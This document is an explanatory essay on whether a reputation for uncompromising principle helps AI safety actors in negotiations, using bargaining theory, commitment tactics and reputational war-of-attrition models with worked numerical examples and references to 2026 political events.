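# Does a reputation for uncompromising principle help or hurt AI safety actors in negotiations?

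## Who are the safety actors, and what counts as being uncompromising?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from people misusing it or from systems acting against the wishes of those running them. Some of this work is technical, but much of it is bargaining, because anyone who wants a company to test a system, delay it or keep it out of some use has to persuade a developer or a government that would often rather carry on. A *safety actor* is a person or organisation that bargains for limits on how people build or use AI. Safety actors include campaign groups, research institutes, regulators, groups of employees and some AI developers.

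People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether to be known for giving no ground. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Four thought that some voices pushed views that were too extreme or too strange. David Krueger, an AI researcher, leaned the other way and thought the field was too scared of sensational language, which gets attention. Three complained that safety people were too close to the leading AI companies. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that many of the respondents criticised, so the interviews show the range of opinion better than how common each view is. The disagreement continued in November 2026, when *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described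 advocates as split between persuading developers to stop advancing AI and making sure that the most responsible developers stay in the lead. Keeping a favoured developer in the lead presumably requires staying on speaking terms with it, which a campaign to halt it does not.

### What each actor can withhold

Firmness does little for a bargainer who has nothing the other side wants. A safety-minded developer has a product, so it can decline a sale or attach conditions to it. Huamani (2026) notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading companies. Anthropic used this leverage when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The leverage is limited, though, because another developer may be willing to sell.

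Employees have their labour and their inside knowledge. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI then all called for AI development to slow down. A large company loses very little labour when one person resigns, so if this resignation mattered, it was probably because of the attention it drew.

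Public officials hold legal power. A regulator with licensing authority can refuse approval, and a prosecutor can go to court, as eight state attorneys general did in October 2026 when they sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Legislators can withhold their votes on a bill. A new House caucus on AI safety had 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, although the White House had steadfastly opposed regulation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Officials are harder to bypass than anyone else on this list because a company cannot choose a friendlier attorney general, though it can still lobby for a federal law that overrides the states.

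Campaign groups and research institutes mostly have their endorsement to bargain with. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the leaders and members of the US Senate a letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), setting out what they would expect of any federal AI law. Outside evaluators, who examine AI systems and company practices, also bargain with their endorsement. The companies evidently value it, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which Huamani explains as offices, badges and company laptops. But evaluators who work in a company's building and on its laptops depend on its continued goodwill.

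Some safety actors also apply pressure through elections. Guardrails Action, a progressive group, warned politicians in October 2026 that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Campaign money backs up such threats. In the 2026 midterm elections, committees on the safety and populist side spent $44.4 million, while committees opposed to regulation spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

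Public trust is the least tangible thing to withhold. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. A company that wants people to believe its systems are safe may therefore need someone else to vouch for them, and that person or group can refuse.

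### A bargain in numbers

The economist Abhinay Muthoo defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties gain by cooperating but disagree about how to cooperate. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo 2000) uses a house sale as an example. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. A sale creates a *surplus* of £20,000, and the price determines how they divide it. If both are equally impatient to settle, they are likely to split it equally and trade at £60,000.

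Each of them may also have an *outside option*, which is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation and dealing with someone else or with no one. If another buyer has offered Aruna £53,000, she will not accept less than that. If Mohan could buy a different house that would leave him £7,000 better off, he will not pay more than £63,000 for Aruna's, since above that price the other house is the better buy. The range of prices that both prefer to no deal then shrinks from £20,000 to £10,000.

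Suppose Aruna is known never to go below her asking price. If she asks £62,000 and Mohan believes her, he does best to pay, because he comes out £8,000 ahead and the other house offers him only £7,000. If she asks £64,000, he buys the other house because he believes she won't lower her price. A reputation for firmness can therefore move the price only within the range both would accept, and if she asks for more than that, it removes the chance that they will haggle their way back in. If Mohan then finds a house that would leave him £18,000 better off, he will pay Aruna no more than £52,000, and no price will suit them both, whatever her character.

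Two further results from Muthoo apply to AI disputes. First, an outside option helps a party only if it is better than what the party would get anyway. If Mohan is already paying Aruna £60,000, a rival offer of £59,000 does not help her, because he knows she would not leave for it. Similarly, a campaign group's threat to walk away carries little weight when everyone can see that walking away would leave the group worse off. Second, a more patient party gets a better deal. If Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price rises towards £69,000. This puts safety actors who believe that disaster is close at a disadvantage, since by their own account they have little time to wait. Developers racing one another are impatient too, which helps a regulator who can delay a launch.

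A safety actor's outcome without a deal also tends to change as talks continue. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson make this point about legislatures in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* (2013). They judge a compromise by whether it, or any feasible alternative, improves on the status quo, which includes whatever follows from inaction. When politicians refuse to compromise, markets and expiring agreements determine the outcome. For AI, this is a reason to accept modest deals, because development continues in the meantime. But feasible alternatives matter too, since a weak law may improve on no law and still be a bad compromise if passing it uses up the support for a stronger one.

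### Refusing to trade a goal, to alter terms, or to keep quiet

People call a safety actor uncompromising for at least three kinds of conduct. It may refuse to trade away a goal, such as preventing the release of systems that nobody can control. It may refuse to alter specific terms, such as a clause in a contract or a bill. Or it may refuse to stop criticising a company in public while it talks to the company in private.

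An actor can be uncompromising in one of these ways and flexible in another. The AI researcher Katja Grace is uncompromising about the goal but relaxed about getting the regulations exactly right, because she thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation (Grace 2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*). She also thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, so she would not keep quiet either. The organisations that wrote to the Senate were firm about terms. Their "minimum threshold" had three parts: binding government standards, legally required independent audits of AI models, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They left whistleblower protections and extra rules on chatbots for children outside that minimum, so they could be flexible about those. The Anthropic researcher who resigned refused to keep quiet, but a person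 can do that and still be open to many different policies.

Being firm on one point and flexible on the rest is ordinary bargaining behaviour, which the psychologist Dean Pruitt calls "firm flexibility". *Flexibility in Conflict Episodes* (Pruitt, 1995) counts six of the most common conflict tactics as firm flexibility, including conceding only up to a point. Gutmann and Thompson's "uncompromising mindset" is broader because it combines standing on principle with a general suspicion of opponents, but a safety actor can stand on principle without being suspicious in this way.

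Cases are hard to judge when the two sides disagree about whether a concession affects the goal or only the terms. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger faulted Conjecture, an AI company that campaigns on risk, for opposing "responsible scaling policies", under which developers promise stronger safeguards as their systems grow more capable. Conjecture objected that the policies did not go far enough. Hubinger thought they were a sensible step, and rejecting them looked to him like stubbornness over terms, but someone who thinks scaling itself is the danger would see signing up as giving up the goal.

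How people talk about compromise can also differ from what they do, so a politician can gain a reputation for never compromising partly through choice of words. Gutmann and Thompson quote a 2010 television interview in which John Boehner, about to become Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was asked whether he had compromised over tax cuts. He replied that he had found common ground, and said of "compromise", "I reject the word."

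### Resolve, honesty and reasonableness

*Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, defines reputation as the collective perception of an actor's character, based on its past actions, and distinguishes it from being liked. One actor can therefore have several reputations at once. A reputation for resolve is the expectation that a party will accept losses before it gives way. A reputation for honesty is the expectation that its statements about the facts and its own intentions will prove true. A reputation for reasonableness is the expectation that it will listen, and will accept a deal that serves both sides when one is offered.

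A safety actor can have any of these without the others. A group that exaggerates risks and never backs down has resolve but not honesty, and officials may reasonably discount its warnings while still fearing its campaigns. Unlike campaign groups, evaluators probably need honesty more than resolve, because an evaluator whose findings nobody believes has nothing of value to withhold.

Experiments suggest that a reputation for toughness can make a bargainer seem less reasonable and lead to a worse deal. *Tough guys finish last* (Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan, 2002) randomly paired novice negotiators with more experienced ones and had them bargain by email. Half the novices were told that their counterpart was expert at claiming value, which means taking the largest share of whatever is on the table, but the researchers had made this reputation up. Those novices judged their counterparts' intentions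 more harshly, bargained more aggressively, and did less to look for trades that would benefit both sides. The pairs gained less in total, and the experienced negotiators lost the advantage that their skill otherwise gave them. *Let your reputation precede you*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports from the same line of research that negotiators known for effective collaboration got better deals. However, the tough negotiators in these experiments had a reputation for greed, and someone known for refusing to budge on a principle might meet either less suspicion or more.

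Audiences also interpret the same act differently. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (Brutger and Kertzer, 2018) used survey experiments and text analysis to study how Americans think about their country's reputation abroad. It found that hawks worried about looking inconsistent, while doves worried just as much about looking belligerent. A campaign group that rejects a watered-down bill may well look steadfast to its donors and unreasonable to the Senate staff who drafted the bill.

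Suspicion of their motives also hurts safety actors. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that outsiders judge the safety movement by how much power its proposals would give it, whatever reasons it offers, and that this had already produced a backlash. He recommended work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public. A later commenter disputed the post's value, arguing that AI safety will polarise American politics as it becomes more prominent, however cooperative its advocates are. If the commenter is right, a reputation for reasonableness helps less in Washington than in private correspondence between two people.

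### Concession, marginalisation and escalation

A firm stand can end in *concession*, where the other side gives up something it would otherwise have kept. It can also end in *marginalisation*, where the other side deals with someone else, so the safety actor loses its place in the decision, or in *escalation*, where the other side makes no offer and responds with punishment or a wider conflict.

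An eligibility clause can marginalise a group even if no one refuses to talk to it. Some draft bills in Congress would create government-licensed bodies to check AI systems. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) relays accounts from people involved in the drafting that the conditions might exclude established evaluators such as METR and Apollo, for example by requiring licensed bodies to be for-profit or barring money from funders with ties to AI companies. This evidence is second-hand, and nothing in it suggests that anyone meant to punish those groups for being difficult.

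Escalation is a more visible response. In 2025, opponents of AI regulation launched Leading the Future, a political spending committee with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. This extended the dispute from bills to the careers of the people voting on them. One stand can also have more than one outcome. For example, a company may concede a clause and then fund its critics' opponents.

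### The missing comparison

Counting wins in the 2026 midterms can't settle whether a reputation for uncompromising principle helps or hurts. Two committees that set out to punish politicians close to the AI industry saw all their targets lose, eleven out of eleven in Gage's tally (one candidate, Husted, was on both lists). But most of the targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. A gentler safety network backed friendly candidates in both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, so party explains most of the results for both the committees and the network. Hiscott and Hendrycks also call it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

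Nobody can observe how the election would have gone if the committees had stayed out of it. The same problem applies to every negotiation. If Aruna holds out and gets £62,000, Mohan might have paid the same amount to a more flexible seller. If he walks away, he might have done so whatever price she asked.

Actors also choose when to stand firm, which distorts the count even when there are many cases. Suppose a campaign group has ten disputes. It stands firm in the four where it expects the other side to give in, and wins three. It is conciliatory in the six hard ones, and wins one. Firmness then succeeds 75 percent of the time and softness about 17 percent, even if the group's manner made no difference. Firmness can also look less effective than it is, when people stand firm only after everything else has failed and the cause is already lost. And outsiders rarely hear about disputes that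 both sides settled quietly.

Tinsley and colleagues avoided these problems by assigning reputations at random, but the people they studied had little at stake. Nobody can randomly assign reputations to governments or AI companies. The closest substitute is to compare disputes that differ in little except how firm the safety actor was known to be, such as two groups making the same demand of the same company in the same month.

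## How can tying one's own hands win concessions?

Aruna could get £62,000 for her house only because Mohan believed she would never lower her price. In an ordinary sale he would have little reason to believe this, because anybody can claim to be stubborn and he knows she would rather take £60,000 than lose him. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a bargainer could solve this problem by making the claim true.

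In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he only says he won't pay more, the seller can ignore him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer saves up to $4,000 by giving up his freedom to pay more.

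The bet is a *commitment*, a step that leaves a bargainer either unable to accept less than it has demanded or worse off if it does. Commitments matter, in Schelling's view, because haggling has no natural stopping point. At any price between the two sides' limits, at least one side would have given more ground if pressed, and the other side knows it. Someone who visibly cannot give more ground ends the haggling, which is why Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls hitting on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

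Few bargainers can place such a bet, but institutions give them other ways to commit themselves. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks, so that management can see the officials would lose their posts if they settled for much less than the union's demand. American negotiators gain when a law fixes their position and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change it. Schelling concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether people tie their own hands deliberately.

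The house buyer's bet works because the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. It also depends on the seller not having already bound herself to $19,000, and on $16,000 leaving her better off than she would be with no sale. Even then she might refuse out of spite, a possibility Schelling mentions and sets aside.

### Threats and promises

A bargainer who would walk away from a bad offer anyway only has to convince the other side of that. Schelling was more interested in threats that would hurt the person who carried them out. Suppose a campaign group thinks a weak AI bill is slightly better than no bill, but threatens to oppose it unless the sponsors add independent audits. If the sponsors refuse, the group would rather support the bill than carry out its threat, and the sponsors can foresee this. So before they decide, the group has to make backing down worse for itself than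 opposing the bill. If it manages that, it will probably never have to oppose the bill.

A large threat is often hard to believe, and Schelling suggested breaking it into small ones. A recipient may not believe a donor government that threatens to end all foreign aid, because ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show the recipient that more will follow. Similarly, an outside evaluator's threat to end its relationship with a developer might look like a bluff, but the evaluator could publish a note each time the developer withheld a test result. This approach works only if both the offence and the punishment come in degrees, so it would not help if a company released a dangerous system all at once.

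A *promise*, in Schelling's sense, is a commitment to the other party in the bargain. The parties need one whenever either could cheat after they agree. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal right to be sued. A corporation needs this right to borrow money, even though it sounds like a burden, because nobody lends to a borrower they can't take to court.

A threat depends on an implied promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Schelling (1960) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if the enemy expects to escape destruction by complying. Similarly, suppose a group threatens a company with bad publicity unless it accepts audits. If the company expects the group to attack it just as hard afterwards, it gains nothing by accepting. A safety actor known for never keeping quiet may therefore make threats that are believed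 but don't work.

### Chicken and brinkmanship

In the game of *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver would most like the other to swerve, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and would least like a crash. If one driver is going too fast to stop and the other realises it, the other has to give way, but if both are going too fast, they crash. A driver who minds a crash less than losing face will never swerve, and so resembles what bargaining theorists call an obstinate type, a party that never accepts less than its stated demand.

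*Brinkmanship* is a way of making a threat that would be too terrible to carry out deliberately. Nobody believes a leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, but a leader can take steps that might lead to war by accident. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) call this "a deliberate and controlled loss of control" in *We haven’t got but one more day*. The risk has to be high enough to make the other side comply and low enough for the side making the threat to tolerate.

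Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. They model the crisis as a thirteen-step game of chicken, with one step for each day. Neither side knows how much the other fears a catastrophe. Each day that both hold out, there is a chance that war breaks out, and that chance rises daily. Sides that fear war most give way early, so the longer both hold out, the more likely each is to be facing an equally tough opponent.

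The risk was hard to control. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent on the day the blockade began. The defence secretary had told the US Navy to be gentler, but it mostly followed its standard procedures. A local Soviet commander shot down an American spy plane because he read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended.

Kennedy also made concessions to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. By 25 October the Soviet leadership was ready to withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, though it kept looking for a better deal. Kennedy offered that promise and also offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, provided the Soviets kept that part secret. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that a frightening threat alone wins concessions. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) goes further, arguing that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over both Cuba and Vietnam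 because he relied on microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War.

Safety actors seldom have anything like a blockade, but employees who circulate a pledge to resign use some of the same logic. Neither the organisers nor management can say how many colleagues would follow through. A mass departure would hurt the company and the people who left, so both sides have a reason to settle before they find out.

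### When both sides commit

If one party can gain by committing, so can the other. Schelling imagines a society in which any offer made with the words "cross my heart" is final, so whoever makes one first wins. But if the two parties bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. They then have no deal, and neither can withdraw its offer.

The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this problem in 1982. In his model, each bargainer stakes out a demand and only afterwards learns how hard it would be to back down. A large demand is tempting because the other side may turn out to be the one that can back down easily. But sometimes backing down is hard for both sides, and they deadlock even though many deals would have suited them both.

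Negotiators can deadlock even when they are rational and know exactly how much there is to divide. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) consider such negotiators when each can make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own plan, they will probably disagree if both follow the same strategy; otherwise, one side takes everything. In 2008 the same economists added the possibility that an attempted commitment fails. Miettinen and Perea, in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, summarise the result as showing that aggressive attempts by both sides may be unavoidable if the parties can commit only before talks begin and can't be sure of succeeding.

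In a simple example, two parties will split 10 units equally unless one of them commits to taking 8. Each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. If only one party succeeds, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both succeed, they get nothing.

Suppose both parties try to tie their own hands. Both succeed with probability *q*², in which case the talks collapse. Otherwise they divide the ten units, and each gets 5 on average because each is equally likely to come out ahead, so each expects 5(1−*q*²). If only one party tries, it expects 8*q* + 5(1−*q*), or 5 + 3*q*, and the other expects 5 − 3*q*.

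| What the parties do | A party's expected share at *q* = 0.5 | At *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 | 5 |
| It tries, the other waits | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| It waits, the other tries | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Both try | 3.75 | 1.8 |

At *q* = 0.5, each party does better by trying, whatever the other does. It expects 6.5 rather than 5 if the other waits, and 3.75 rather than 3.5 if the other tries. Both therefore try, a quarter of talks fail, and each party expects 3.75, although each would have had 5 if both had waited.

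If the other party tries to commit, trying is still the best reply when 5(1−*q*²) > 5 − 3*q*, which holds for any positive *q* below 0.6. Above 0.6 the game becomes chicken. At *q* = 0.8, a party does better to wait and take its 2.6 if it expects the other to try, and to try if it expects the other to wait. If they can tell who will give way, the talks succeed. If they can't, and each chooses at random with odds that make trying and waiting equally good for the other, each tries three times in four. Talks then fail 36 percent of the time, and each party expects only 3.2. A more reliable way of committing therefore helps a party that alone has it, but when both have it, talks can fail more often than they did with a less reliable one.

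The size of the demand also matters. If each party could commit only to 6, the game would become chicken once *q* passed 0.2, and even parties choosing at random would fail to agree just 4 percent of the time. If each could commit to all ten, both would try to do so at every *q* below 1, because giving way would leave a party with nothing, which is no better than failing to agree.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which the cost of backing down grows with the amount conceded. Suppose that cost is half a unit for every unit conceded, and that a company has publicly demanded 8 of the ten units. If a safety actor also demands 8, the company must concede 6 to accept the remaining 2. Backing down costs it 3, which would leave it at minus 1, so it does better to let the talks fail. A more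 modest demand makes it easier for the company to retreat. If the safety actor demands 6, the company concedes 4 at a cost of 2 and gets 4 units, which leaves it 2 ahead.

People in experiments commit less greedily than players in these models. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena divide €12 in pairs, with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. One player proposed a split, and if the other refused it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some sessions the responder could first commit to a minimum. A purely selfish responder would commit to €10, because a proposer who refused to meet that minimum would get only €2. No responder did this. They committed to about €6.45 on average, and most often to exactly half. By the late rounds, almost every pair in the sessions with commitment reached agreement, even when both players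 could commit, while pairs who had no way to commit still failed fairly often.

This is encouraging for commitment as a tactic. It also fits an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Chlaß and Miettinen, in which proposers conceded more when responders had made it too expensive for themselves to back down. But the students were dividing €12, which has an obvious fair split. A developer that wants to release a system and a group that wants it withheld may disagree about what an even split would be, and each may sincerely think its own demand is the moderate one. The students' commitments were also fully visible and never failed, which is rare outside a laboratory.

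The voting rule matters when more than two parties bargain. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that wasteful outcomes are always possible when everyone must consent, but that no equilibrium involves waste under majority rule. A majority can presumably leave out whoever demands the most. A legislator who vows to reject any AI bill without audits therefore has strong leverage if the bill's sponsors need every vote. If they have votes to spare, the vow is more likely to sideline the legislator.

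### Policies, charters, pledges and contract clauses

A safety actor can make its commitment visible by publishing a policy. Schelling thought such positions hold better when they rest on a principle, because the other side can ask why a figure such as $2.07½ an hour could not be a few cents less. By the same reasoning, a developer could more easily defend "no release without an outside audit" than "no release with less than eleven weeks of testing".

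Vague wording can ruin a policy. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan, which financed Europe's recovery after the war, said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set the amounts they would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and its announcement was not very believable. A vague policy also lets the other side argue that its preferred deal already complies. Secrecy can weaken a commitment too, because a developer that signs a classified contract can back down without its public finding out. A company can also usually rewrite its own policy.

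A commitment written into a charter is harder for negotiators to undo. Schelling gives the example of a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A developer's negotiators could similarly tell a government customer that the charter forbids a certain use and that only the trustees can amend it. As some support for this, Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which parties did better when they bargained through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see.

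The weakness of a charter is that the customer can talk to the trustees. Schelling noticed the same flaw in the house buyer's bet. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refused, which would leave the third party with nothing. He concluded that most contractual commitments just move the negotiation to other people. A charter therefore protects a developer only to the extent that its trustees can withstand pressure, and it offers little protection if they owe their seats to the executives who want the deal. Schelling's remedy was to involve so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be impractical.

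The main attraction of a pledge to members is that a campaign leader can make it before talks open. She can promise to resign sooner than endorse a bill without audits. Backing down would then bring what political scientists call an audience cost, a penalty from her own supporters. She has to make the pledge early and make sure the bill's sponsors hear of it. If they have already promised their own donors a bill without audits, her pledge only produces the same stalemate as the two letters. A leader who has persuaded her members that anything less than full audits is a betrayal may also be unable to accept a good offer. Schelling advises someone in this position to reinterpret the original commitment so that the concession looks consistent with it, preferably in a way that convinces the other side too.

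The other side also needs a way to comply. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling warns that an enemy with no tolerable way out may react "like a trapped lion". A contract clause can provide a way out by stating exactly what a developer must do and what the safety actor will do in return. Someone must be able to check both. For example, an evaluator knows whether it received access thirty days before release, whereas nobody can verify a promise to test a system "adequately". However, a developer can give access on time and still release an unsafe system.

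Whether a clause ties anyone's hands depends on who can waive it. If a developer's contract with a government forbids using its system for surveillance, the government can propose deleting that clause at any time, and the developer is free to agree. The clause protects the developer against a quiet change of use but does not help it resist an open demand. A promise to a different party would help more. If the developer had already guaranteed its other customers that no buyer would get looser terms, it could tell the government that giving way would breach all those contracts. The government might still reply that it will compensate those customers or buy from someone else.

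## How much is a reputation for never yielding worth?

Schelling's house buyer needed a bet that the seller could see. Few safety actors can arrange anything so definite, and many rely on their reputations instead. A developer may have heard that a group never settles but not know whether this is true. In the model in *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), that suspicion can help even a group that would settle for less, because the group can hold out and hope that the developer mistakes it for one that never settles.

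### Demands, impatience and suspicion

Suppose a safety actor and a developer are negotiating an agreement that would benefit both. For example, a research institute might offer to vouch for a system if the developer gives it access and fixes the faults it finds. Call the total benefit 1. The safety actor demands a share α₁ and the developer demands a share α₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. From then on, each party either holds out or concedes. If the developer concedes, the safety actor gets α₁ and the developer gets 1 − α₁.

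The rates r₁ and r₂ measure how impatient the two parties are. At a rate of 10 percent a month, an agreement next month is worth about a tenth less to a party than the same agreement today. The developer believes the safety actor is an obstinate type with probability z₁, and the safety actor believes the developer is one with probability z₂. A party that is not obstinate is flexible, meaning it would rather accept the other side's terms than never agree.

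A party can have good reasons to be obstinate, although Abreu and Gul call obstinate types "irrational". In their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) describe a model by the economist Deepal Basak in which some bargainers consider any share below a certain level worse than no deal, so they never accept less. Flexible bargainers imitate them for a while before conceding. A campaign group that sincerely thinks a weak audit law is worse than none is obstinate in this way.

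Nobody in the game makes a counter-offer, which looks unrealistic. Abreu and Gul justify this by proving that when both parties can make offers often, a small concession leads almost at once to a complete one. Any concession shows that a party is flexible, which gives an opponent who might still be obstinate good reason to keep insisting. However, Fanning and Wolitzky point out that small changes in demands did not bring immediate agreement in early bargaining experiments. A safety actor can therefore probably trade a few minor points without losing its whole position.

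### How quickly each side gives way

Once the parties have made their demands they are in a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both pay to wait and each hopes the other will give up first. Consider a flexible safety actor deciding whether to wait a little longer. If it concedes now, it gets 1 − α₂. Putting this off costs it r₁(1 − α₂) a month in lost value. The benefit of waiting is that the developer may concede in the meantime, which would give the safety actor α₁ instead of 1 − α₂, a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1. If the developer concedes at a rate of λ₂ a month, waiting and conceding are equally good when

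r₁(1 − α₂) = λ₂(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Rearranging this gives the developer's concession rate, and the same reasoning from the developer's side gives the safety actor's:

λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1)

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1)

Conceding and holding out have to be equally good for a flexible safety actor, because otherwise the contest would not last. If the safety actor did better by conceding, it would concede immediately. If it did better by holding out for another month whatever happened, a flexible developer would gain nothing by waiting through that month and would concede at the start of it.

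Each party's rate of giving way depends on the other party's impatience. An impatient safety actor will keep waiting only if the developer is likely to give way soon, so the developer's rate (λ₂) rises with the safety actor's impatience (r₁).

Since only flexible parties ever concede, a party looks more likely to be obstinate the longer it holds out. If F₁(t) is the probability that the safety actor has conceded by month t, its reputation at that point is

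z₁(t) = z₁ / (1 − F₁(t)).

After the opening moment, the safety actor's reputation compounds at the rate λ₁. If the actor does not concede at the start, its reputation would reach 1, or certainty, after T₁ = −ln z₁ / λ₁ months. The developer's time, T₂, has the same form.

### Who gives way at the start

In equilibrium, the two sides' reputations for obstinacy must reach certainty at the same moment. Suppose the safety actor's reputation reached certainty first. A flexible developer would then know that it faced an obstinate opponent and would concede immediately. But a flexible safety actor would anticipate this concession and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so it could not have been conceding at the steady rate that the equilibrium requires.

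The party with the longer time to certainty therefore has to catch up, and it does so by conceding with some probability at the very start. If it turns out not to have conceded, its opponent takes this as strong evidence of obstinacy, and its reputation jumps by just enough for the two to finish together. When the developer is the slower party, the probability that it concedes at once is

F₂(0) = 1 − z₂ / z₁^(λ₂/λ₁).

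Suppose both parties demand 60 percent and discount the future at 10 percent a month, and the chance of being obstinate is 20 percent for the safety actor and 5 percent for the developer. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 20 percent a month. At that rate, the safety actor would need to hold out for 8 months to convince the other side that it is certainly obstinate, and the developer would need 15. Because the developer would take longer, it gives way at once with probability 1 − 0.05/0.2, or 0.75. If it doesn't, the perceived chance that it is obstinate rises from 5 percent to 20 percent, equal to the safety actor's, and the contest can last up to eight months.

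If the developer's impatience is halved to 5 percent a month, waiting hurts it less, so the safety actor can concede more slowly and still give the developer a reason to wait. But when flexible safety actors concede more slowly, holding out is weaker evidence of obstinacy, so the safety actor's reputation grows only half as fast as before. The safety actor is now the one that may have to give way at once, with a probability of about 0.11.

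| | Equal impatience | Developer half as impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Safety actor's concession rate | 20% a month | 10% a month |
| Developer's concession rate | 20% a month | 20% a month |
| Safety actor's time to certainty | 8.0 months | 16.1 months |
| Developer's time to certainty | 15.0 months | 15.0 months |
| Who may give way at once | Developer, probability 0.75 | Safety actor, probability 0.11 |
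| Flexible safety actor's expected share | 55% | 40% |
| Flexible developer's expected share | 40% | 42% |

Against a more patient developer, the safety actor's expected share falls from 55 to 40 percent, even though its reputation is still four times as strong as the developer's. It would get the same 40 percent by accepting the developer's terms on the first day, so its reputation adds nothing. The reputation would help only if the chance that the safety actor is obstinate rose above 22 percent. A reputation for never yielding is therefore much more useful against a developer with a launch date to meet than against one that can comfortably wait a year.

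### What a stronger reputation buys

If both sides are equally impatient, a flexible safety actor that the developer thinks is 5 percent likely to be obstinate can expect 40 percent of the benefit. Its expected share rises to 50 percent if the developer puts that likelihood at 10 percent, to 55 percent if it is 20 percent, and to 58 percent if it is 50 percent. Most of the gain comes from having a somewhat stronger reputation for obstinacy than the developer has. After that, heavy spending on looking more obstinate gains a group little, because it can never get more than the 60 percent it has demanded.

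Asking for more also has limits. The next table uses the original figures except for the safety actor's demand, and assumes that the developer's suspicion stays at 20 percent whatever the demand.

| Safety actor's demand | Chance that the developer gives way at once | Safety actor's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 48% |
| 60% | 75% | 55% |
| 70% | 57% | 57% |
| 80% | None | 40% |

Raising its demand from 60 to 70 percent gains the safety actor about two percentage points, but raising it to 80 percent loses everything the actor had gained from its reputation. A large demand leaves the developer little to gain by conceding, so the developer loses little by delaying. Against the patient developer, lowering the demand from 60 to 50 percent raises the safety actor's expected share from 40 to about 43 percent.

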